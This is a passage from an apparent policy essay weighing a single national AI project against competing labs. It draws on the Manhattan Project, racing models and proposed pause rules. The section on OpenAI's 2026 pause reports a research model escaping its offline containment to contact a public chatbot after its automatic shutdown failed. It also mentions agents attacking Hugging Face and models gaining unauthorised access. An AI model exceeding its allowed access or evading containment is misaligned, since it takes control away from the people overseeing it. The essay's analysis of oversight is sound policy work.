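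Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, heard late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He asked to go home and left around Christmas. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Security officers suspected him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He rebutted their evidence but still had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not prompt them to reconsider staying. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that some had stayed to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

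The project's leaders never tied the bomb to Germany as closely as the scientists did. In May 1943 the Military Policy Committee discussed dropping the first one on the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, partly because Japan would learn less than Germany from a bomb that failed to explode. Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy. The news from Strasbourg therefore removed one of his several reasons for continuing the project.

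The money already spent also made the Manhattan Project hard to stop. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of success, and that failure would bring relentless investigation. He suggested a review by scientists from outside the project, but none took place. The managers now had a strong personal interest in finishing, because a working bomb would be their best defence in any investigation.

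### Where the objections went

By the spring of 1945 most of the dissent was about using the bomb, because the plants were already producing material for it. Leo Szilard, who had helped Albert Einstein write the 1939 letter urging Roosevelt to support uranium research, tried to see President Truman in May. The White House sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Byrnes thought the bomb might make the Soviet Union easier to manage, and Szilard left dismayed.

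Stimson, the secretary of war, had just set up an Interim Committee to advise on the bomb. Byrnes, Bush and Conant were members, and the scientists Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence advised them. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. The members had discussed a harmless demonstration mainly over lunch the day before.

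Ten days later James Franck and six colleagues at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, completed the Franck Report. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy trust in the United States and start an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of many countries. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Stimson. Compton left it with Stimson's office, with a note pointing out that Franck's group had not considered the lives a longer war might cost. On 16 June the four scientific advisers reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems, and the committee kept to its recommendation.

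Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy and a member of the committee, then changed his mind. On 27 June he proposed giving Japan a few days' warning, but the plan stayed the same.

In July, 70 scientists at Chicago signed a petition that Szilard had written. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on terms made public in detail, and to consider his moral responsibilities even then. Szilard sent it through official channels, and it reached Groves through Compton and Groves's deputy. Groves held it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office. Truman was abroad at the Potsdam conference, and there is no evidence that he saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

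Compton had also arranged a poll of 150 scientists at Chicago. Only 15 per cent wanted to let the military use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. The most popular answer, chosen by 46 per cent, was a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Such a demonstration could have meant bombing anything from an empty harbour to a city, so the poll is weak evidence of how many would have objected to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

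All these objections passed through someone who was running the project or had already endorsed its plans, and nobody had to answer them. Through a better channel, the petition would have reached Truman, but he might well have made the same decision. He wanted to end the war quickly, and his senior advisers had told him that the bomb could help.

### Mistaken races

Germany's leaders decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, before the United States had built its main plants. They expected a bomb to take several years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the labour and materials for other weapons. For most of the project, the Americans were racing a rival that had dropped out. If they had not feared a German bomb, they might have spent far less during the war, and the first atomic bomb might have arrived years later.

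Starting the Manhattan Project was still reasonable. German chemists had discovered fission in 1938, and Germany had first-rate physicists, control of Czech uranium mines and, from 1940, a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for reactors. Even a brief German monopoly on the bomb could have decided the war. Einstein later called signing the 1939 letter to Roosevelt a great mistake, but added that the danger of a German bomb gave him some justification. Intelligence can also underestimate a rival's progress. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one that August.

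The decision to start the Manhattan Project is easier to defend than the failure to review that decision. The United States did look for evidence of Germany's progress toward a bomb, but Groves oversaw much of that search as well as the American bomb project. No rule required anyone to reconsider the project if the search found nothing.

American officials made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, they feared a "missile gap". Some estimates projected that the Soviet Union would have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, recalled that the evidence showed only four, against about 40 American missiles. He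 had believed he was helping to prevent a Soviet first strike, but came to see that fear as an illusion. The United States kept building anyway and had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1967. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara settled on that number partly as a compromise with the Air Force, which wanted many more.

A country that stops unilaterally may not persuade its rival to stop. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspections. Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating, and partly for that reason secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The American decision was probably still right, since the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But a country that stopped training frontier AI would need some way to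 show that it had stopped.

### How SEMATECH's public money ended

SEMATECH began with a plan for five years of federal support. Congress kept funding it after that, so the deadline alone did not stop the project. But the deadline did force the consortium to return to Congress and justify its funding, which the Manhattan Project never had to do in public.

SEMATECH also had a goal that outsiders could check. It set out to make chips with progressively finer circuits, and in early 1993 it produced features 0.35 micrometres wide using only American equipment. American firms regained the largest share of the world chip market at about the same time. Whether or not SEMATECH caused that recovery, the emergency that had justified the subsidy was over. When its chief executive asked for no more federal money in 1994, the members had reason to replace that money themselves and could afford to do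 so.

However, only the subsidy ended. SEMATECH kept working and later admitted foreign firms, so it shows how a government can leave a joint project, which is easier than stopping one.

An AI project could adopt the same features, but each would work differently. Congress could make the project's authority expire after two years unless legislators voted to renew it. The vote would force a public debate, though legislators would probably renew the project whenever a rival seemed close. A measurable goal would be harder to define, because people disagree about what counts as AGI and a project that reached it would have strong reasons to build something better. Federal funding that the labs could replace themselves might even be a disadvantage, because ending it would leave them in charge of the project.

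### A lead can be a reason to continue

Aschenbrenner argued that a merged American project could use part of its lead to be cautious. In principle, a project a year ahead could stop for six months and still be first. But the people who control the project would have to be willing to give up some of the lead. In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and gave its large lead over China as a reason. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the remark a day after OpenAI announced that it had halted its most advanced training.

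A project founded to beat China would make this attitude harder to change. Its leaders would have asked Congress for money by arguing that delay was dangerous, so a pause would look like an admission that they had been wrong. They would also have an incentive to believe reports that China was catching up. The same week, though, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers. A pause would be easier to defend if the two governments also learned enough about each other's projects to tell whether they were racing.

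### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI paused training after a research model that should have been working offline found a gap in the company's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot on 20 September. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

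OpenAI next halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools. According to the incident report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company wrote that "we" had decided on the wider pause, which leaves open whether its executives, board or safety staff made the final decision. It also set its own conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to run further tests in which people or AI agents attacked the system.

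During the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the exercise also helped other organisations. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company fixed the flaws, tightened its security and barred internet access before it resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI abandoned the run that had escaped and planned a new one with further work on the model's behaviour.

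The episode shows that a lab with strong rivals can stop for a short time, but it is much weaker evidence about longer stops. OpenAI had found a specific fault that its engineers could repair and test within days. If it had instead suspected that a model was hiding dangerous aims, it might have needed months or years to find out, and its competitors would have kept working. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. It had already paused some of its training in August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the Senate was investigating that attack.

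A pause by one lab also does nothing to fix the same problem at other labs. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access during testing too, after being accidentally given internet access.

OpenAI has since argued for limits that would apply to every lab. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported that they described the September pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that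 a lab holding back alone can fall behind. They did not say exactly where the first limit should be or how a lab would pass the safety check there.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that the labs' scores are not comparable because each lab tests its models on its own private code. He also warned that a limit on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs and may be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which had almost the same prediction score but were rated 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. A single project could make the scores comparable by testing every model on the same code, but it would still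 need a limit that covered everything it did after pretraining.

### Pause rules for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes much stronger rules for stopping. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by telling a designated senior colleague, who would have to carry out the decision. People would take turns in this post, and whoever held it would have no contact with the model, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The employee who called the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and a credible threat would be reported to the board and a senior official within several more hours. The president could also order a halt. She compares the system with Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can stop production by pulling a cord.

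| Decision | OpenAI in September 2026 | Hastings-Woodhouse's project |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a run at once | An automatic system, which failed, and then a person | Any technical employee, or the president, through the designated colleague |
| Extending the stop | The company | Increasingly senior managers, and finally the board |
| Resuming work | The company, after checking its own repairs | The board, after hearing a safety case |

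The September run would have tested these rules. It continued for two and a half hours after a person had acknowledged the alert, which is more time than her employee would have been given to write the justification. Authority to stop a run is of little use if the switch doesn't work, so the project would need to practise halting real runs.

If everyone can pause the work, a spy or a disgruntled employee could sabotage it by interrupting it repeatedly. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than about an hour. She also considers letting staff only request a pause, but a fast-moving danger might cause harm before the request is answered. Losing an hour of training to an unnecessary pause seems minor by comparison.

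Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single project could hold to its limits more easily than competing labs, because no domestic rival would gain by ignoring them. She notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards. Hastings-Woodhouse would make them a condition of proceeding, even though she doubts that anyone can yet write an adequate one for models much more advanced than today's. She accepts that long pauses would therefore be likely, and wants the project's leaders to be willing to give up on building AGI quickly if they cannot do it safely.

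Her rules reverse the default of 1945, when work on the bomb continued unless someone with enough power intervened. Her checkpoints come before and after pretraining, before internal use and before a model gains new permissions. But they cover whether the model is safe, not whether the foreign rival is still racing, which was what mattered to Rotblat. Her geopolitics division would collect evidence about the rival, but the project would also need a fixed date on which someone outside it had to read that evidence and decide whether to go on.

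## Safety culture in one project and in competing labs

A rule that lets any engineer stop a training run helps only if engineers are willing to use it. Safety culture means the habits that determine whether people in an organisation report, investigate and act on danger. Competition can damage those habits by putting anyone who stops to check at a disadvantage, which is a race to the bottom. It can also improve them if customers, staff and rivals notice which labs are careless, which is a race to the top. The safety case for merging the labs depends on which effect is larger and on whether a merger would end the competition.

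### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to the bottom on safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

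A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

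Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position in 2013, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. With *n* teams, the level of safety from which no team gains by departing alone is

*s* = µ / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

### Two teams, worked through

With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the formula gives *s* = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If one team cuts its safety from 0.5 to 0.49 while the other stays at 0.5, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. A win is worth 0.5 to it, because its AI works half the time, and a loss is worth nothing, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to fail, which lowers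 its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects cancel, so the team has no reason to change its safety level.

If both teams had started at 0.8, the same cut would have gained a team 0.008 and still lost it 0.005, so each would have kept cutting. Both end up worse off than if they could commit to complete safety. At 0.5 each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, whereas with complete safety each would win half the time with an AI that was certain to work, and could expect 0.5.

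The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous in every column of the table. Information about capabilities also makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak will drop precautions to have any chance of winning. If all capabilities are public, the leader needs only enough speed to keep the second team from competing. Its safety therefore depends on the size of its lead divided by the enmity between teams (*e*), so a narrow lead leaves almost no room for caution.

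Extra teams can occasionally reduce the risk of disaster. If µ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 4.0 per cent with five teams and 4.7 per cent with two. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce their number.

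### What carries the result

A single team in this model would be perfectly safe, because the only drawback of precautions is losing ground to a rival. Real projects have other reasons to neglect safety, including budgets, deadlines and ignorance. NASA had no domestic rival in flying astronauts when it lost two shuttles. So although the model can show how racing adds danger, it isn't evidence that a merged project would be safe.

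Two further assumptions are that the slightest lead wins the race and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relaxed both in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. If the weaker competitor sometimes wins by luck, competitors gain less by cutting corners, and the race is usually safer. Information about rivals also becomes less harmful, because competitors who find they are far apart have less reason to race, although those who find they are close have more. Letting the losers cause disasters makes the race more dangerous, because laggards take more risks than leaders and everyone has an incentive to leave some of the safety work to others. Disasters caused by losers seem realistic for AI, since a lab in third place still runs very capable models.

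The original model also has each team choose its safety level once, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. The chance of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits, grows as the leading firm's capabilities get further ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold back without a merger or a regulator. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. Labs keep their newest models private for a while, so outside knowledge of those models could make a pause more stable, although in the 2013 model the same knowledge made a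 close race worse.

### A merger or a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how the chance of catastrophe changes with the number of racing labs. In its calibration, the chance is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. These levels are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the reward for speed so that three labs would race as fast as that scenario assumed. The differences between the cases are more informative, though they too depend on the model.

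Each of *N* labs in Gan's model accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the industry's total hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of commercial leadership, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the leader. For three labs the threshold is about 8.3 per cent, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for leadership. With one lab there is no contest and the threshold falls to 0.25 per cent, so the lab would slow down for a much smaller gain in safety.

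In the model, a limit on research that bound every lab would have the same effect as a merger. It would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 6 per cent by stretching the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. If only one lab slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow somewhat, but the chance would fall only to 57 per cent. The model is therefore a strong reason for common rules and a weaker one for a merger, which would be preferable mainly if officials could not enforce the rules on separate companies, any of which would still gain a lead by secretly breaking them.

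*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also found that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. A firm that dropped out would still suffer a disaster caused by a rival's AGI, so it has no reason to stop trying to win. Consolidation can help in some versions of the model, but so can adding a competitor. According to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), a government project that put safety before speed could make the private labs more cautious. Such a project would leave the labs in business.

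### Four chances of disaster or one

Even if none of them is racing, several labs give disasters more chances to happen, just as they give spies more chances to steal a model. If four labs each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup> = 18.5 per cent.

A single project would be safer than the competing labs together only if its own risk were below 18.5 per cent, which is more than three times the risk of any one lab.

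As with thefts, the labs' failures may be correlated, since they use similar training methods, hire from the same small group of researchers and read each other's papers. If their failures were perfectly correlated, so that all four caused a disaster or none did, the combined risk would be 5 per cent, and one project would lower the risk only if it were safer than a single lab is now. Most real cases would lie between perfect correlation and independent failures. If a shared flaw gave all four labs a 3 per cent risk and separate failures brought each lab's total to 5 per cent, the combined risk would be 10.8 per cent.

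The number of risky decisions matters as much as the number of organisations. If a merged project carried out the same four training runs, each with an independent 5 per cent risk of disaster, the total risk would still be 18.5 per cent. If it cut the risk of each run to 2 per cent but used its larger supply of chips for ten runs, the total would be almost the same, at 18.3 per cent. The merger reduces this kind of risk only if the project trains fewer dangerous models or makes each one much safer.

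Separate labs also give the world more chances to find a reliable way to control advanced AI. If each of four labs had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding one, the chance that at least one lab would succeed would be 59 per cent. A single project with the same researchers might do better than any one of those labs, but it might also back one approach and drop the others. The extra attempts help most if the successful lab shares its method and the others adopt it before anyone causes a disaster.

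### How rivals can make each other safer

Forethought argues that competition could set off a race to the top on safety in several ways. Labs have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems. They can publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors. They can also sell safer products, as long as customers want safety and can tell which products are safer.

The condition about customers is hard to meet. A company will notice if a model invents legal cases or deletes the company's files, and can switch to a competitor. It probably won't notice if a model that behaves well in ordinary use would resist its developers given the chance. Customers may also choose a more capable model with known faults over a safer one that does less. Competition should therefore improve everyday reliability more than protection against rare disasters.

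Rival labs can investigate faults that customers can't see, because they employ people who know how such models fail. Their criticism is self-interested, but others can check a specific claim about a model. After a merger, nearly all the people best able to find such faults would work for the project whose models they were judging.

Forethought is unsure whether competition to build AGI would do more to raise safety standards or to lower them. It compares a merged project with several labs under good regulation, since regulators could limit the worst of the racing while preserving the rivalry. This comparison is fair only if the government can regulate the labs well, and Forethought lists the possibility that it can't among the main ways its conclusion could be wrong. The same government would also have to design and supervise a merged project.

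### Dissent without another employer

Competing labs also give unhappy researchers the option of moving to another lab. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling AI much more capable than people, resigned and said publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products. Later that month he joined Anthropic to do similar work. OpenAI lost an experienced researcher to a competitor, so managers had a practical reason to care about such complaints.

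Some people who leave start new labs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's safety research with Leike, founded Safe Superintelligence, which the website Frontier Voices describes as an attempt to build safe superintelligence away from commercial pressure. A new lab may set a better example, but it also adds another competitor.

If one project employed everyone working on frontier models, a researcher who objected would have to stay, leave the field or go abroad. The government could forbid her to take what she knew to a foreign lab, and secrecy rules might stop her from explaining why she had resigned. Joseph Rotblat faced a similar restriction when he left Los Alamos in 1944. Managers would still lose her skills if she left, but she could not take them to a domestic competitor.

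In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the possibility of leaving can either strengthen or weaken internal criticism. Managers listen more to people who might leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and those who remain complain less. A single project might therefore keep critics who would otherwise have moved to a more cautious lab. Whether that helped would depend on whether the project had to answer them. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed dissent panel would matter much more in such a project than in one of several labs.

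Leaving can be difficult even when there are rivals. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him his shares. OpenAI dropped the requirement after it became public. A merged project could write similar terms into its contracts and back them with secrecy law. The law creating the project would need to give staff an outside body to complain to, and preferably another place to work with a security clearance.

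### How the labs behaved in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, which is good evidence that rivals can scrutinise each other. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were very good at protecting hidden instructions but worse than OpenAI's reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round safeguards). On tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more errors.

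PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. The exercise was more than advertising, since both companies published results that reflected well on a competitor. OpenAI said that most of the weaknesses Anthropic identified were already among its research priorities, though Anthropic had also tested some unusual situations, such as whistleblowing.

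This kind of scrutiny depends on access, which a competitor can withdraw. SQ Magazine noted that Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's use of Claude over violations of Anthropic's terms of service. Public criticism requires less cooperation from the competitor. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it by name. xAI published a report the following month, when customers were already using the model. The criticism may have hastened the report, although xAI might have published one anyway.

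There is also evidence of corner-cutting. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for GPT-4, and that people familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Faster testing isn't necessarily worse, but some dangerous abilities appear only after testers have worked with a model for weeks.

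The labs' written policies show the effect of competition more directly. That same month OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, dropped its commitment not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Co-founder Jared Kaplan said it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead, which is very close to the reasoning in the racing model.

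Other changes strengthened safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies had written rules that required such protections once a model became capable enough, and their models reached that point at about the same time, although one company may also have influenced the other.

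On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast labs develop AI. In Gan's model, the extra safety work the accord encourages would lower the danger, but labs would use part of the gain to race faster. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 per cent with racing, compared with about 4 per cent under a common rule on research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

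Reputation seems to have encouraged labs to test and publish, which is a relatively small burden. Promises that could force a lab to stop while its rivals continued have been weaker. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was an exception, but it lasted less than two weeks.

Departures of safety staff are harder to interpret. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that even a lab that wanted to develop AGI responsibly could face competitors who cut corners to catch up. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not accuse the company of a particular safety failure or move to a rival. People also leave for money, new interests or exhaustion, and the public hears mostly from those who publish their reasons. These statements support the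 idea that staff feel competitive pressure, but they don't show how much that pressure changed the labs' decisions.

Independent grades suggest that competition does not push every lab to the same safety standard. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has a panel of outside experts grade the companies. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers received Ds. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI at or above human level. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive lab would score badly.

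If the institute's grades are roughly right, a merged project's safety would depend heavily on which lab's habits it adopted. Using the best lab's practices for all frontier work could remove the danger posed by the worst labs, but putting a weaker lab or new managers chosen for speed in charge would spread poor habits to everyone. Even the best lab's grade was mediocre, so a merger would not by itself create a good safety culture.

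### Racing inside one project

Forethought points out that teams within a single project could still race each other. Researchers would compete for computing power, promotion and the chance for their design to become the next main model. A safety team would have to compete with them for computing power. When Leike left OpenAI, he said his safety team there had sometimes struggled to get enough for its research.

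The racing model suggests that a race between teams in one project would be milder than a race between companies. Colleagues share in each other's success, so their enmity (*e*) should be lower, but they also know more about each other's progress. With two teams, µ = 1 and every capability public, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent. This is a large improvement, but the race is still dangerous. A project's managers could reduce the risk further by rewarding teams for finding faults and by giving safety research a budget that other teams could not take.

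Some rivalry inside a project may be worth keeping. In 1952 the US Atomic Energy Commission opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, after critics complained that Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The two laboratories competed for decades to design new warheads, but the government has also had each review the other's work. A merged AI project could likewise keep two teams to review each other's work. They would need separate managers, because a shared manager who wanted to meet a deadline could overrule both.

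### Racing with China

Merging the American labs would not remove China from the race, and it could make the race more hostile. Suppose four American labs and one Chinese project are competing, µ is 1, enmity is 0.5 and every team's capability is public. The racing model gives a 67 per cent chance of disaster. If the American labs merge, leaving two teams, and enmity stays the same, the chance falls to 42 per cent. But if the merger turns a commercial contest into a national one and doubles the enmity to 1, the chance returns to 67 per cent.

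The example leaves out the size of the American lead over China. Aschenbrenner hoped a merged project would use part of that lead to proceed more cautiously, but Forethought is unsure that a merger would widen it. Pooled computing power would speed up American work, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it down. China might also respond by merging its own developers or by trying to disrupt American work, for instance by blockading Taiwan.

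A larger American lead might not make China more careful either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a simplified AI race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. This may be partly because safe development is worthwhile only when disaster is very likely. In a version of the game where each player either always develops safely or never does, safe development by all players is stable only if unsafe development carries at least about a 52 per cent chance of losing everything. Players in an experiment have much less to lose than governments, so the finding is suggestive at best.

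How states behave may depend on how hostile they are to each other. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races for risky military technology, implies that a lagging state will not use a dangerous technology before catching up if the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states choose between racing and pausing, and in some conditions self-interest leads both to pause. Their choice depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of superintelligence and how uncertain they are about the technology. A merger might affect the gap but would do little to change the other three.

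Beliefs about the race could do as much harm as the race itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind. The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the contest with China is not really a race and is not worth running. If they are right, a national project founded to win it would be taking risks for very little benefit.

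American labs already cooperate against Chinese competitors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information about attempts to copy their models by collecting their outputs. They were protecting a shared commercial interest, so we can infer little from their cooperation about whether they would slow down together. But it does show that companies can get some of the benefits of a united front while still competing.

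## Oversight of one project and of competing labs

Even a careful lab can misjudge its own models, so it matters whether outsiders can see its work and make it change course. In late 2026, quite a few outsiders can see some of the American labs' work. Federal staff test models before release, independent evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and state officials are suing OpenAI. But no federal law defines when a model is too dangerous to train or sell, so most of this oversight depends on the labs' consent or on informal pressure from the White House.

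### Executive Order 14409

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, told several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

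Defense One (2026) reported that an earlier outline had asked for 90 days, and that the White House had scrapped a stricter version two weeks before the signing because companies complained of overregulation. The order is also narrow, and might never cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen or deceived its own developers.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models too, under voluntary agreements with every major American lab. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Developers sometimes supplied versions with weaker safeguards so that testers could look for national security risks. The centre has much better access than the public, but the agreements do not let it hold back a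 model's release.

The government soon went beyond the order's wording. Within two weeks the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. In late June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary programme had become a preapproval system. The administration had revoked public access to Fable over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request.

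The legal site Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system unless Congress had authorised one. Even if that is true, it may make little difference, because a company that wants federal contracts and goodwill has a reason to obey a request that no court would enforce, and no court reviews the request if the company obeys. The White House can therefore make labs change course, but outsiders can't check whether it treats them all consistently.

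### The unpublished framework

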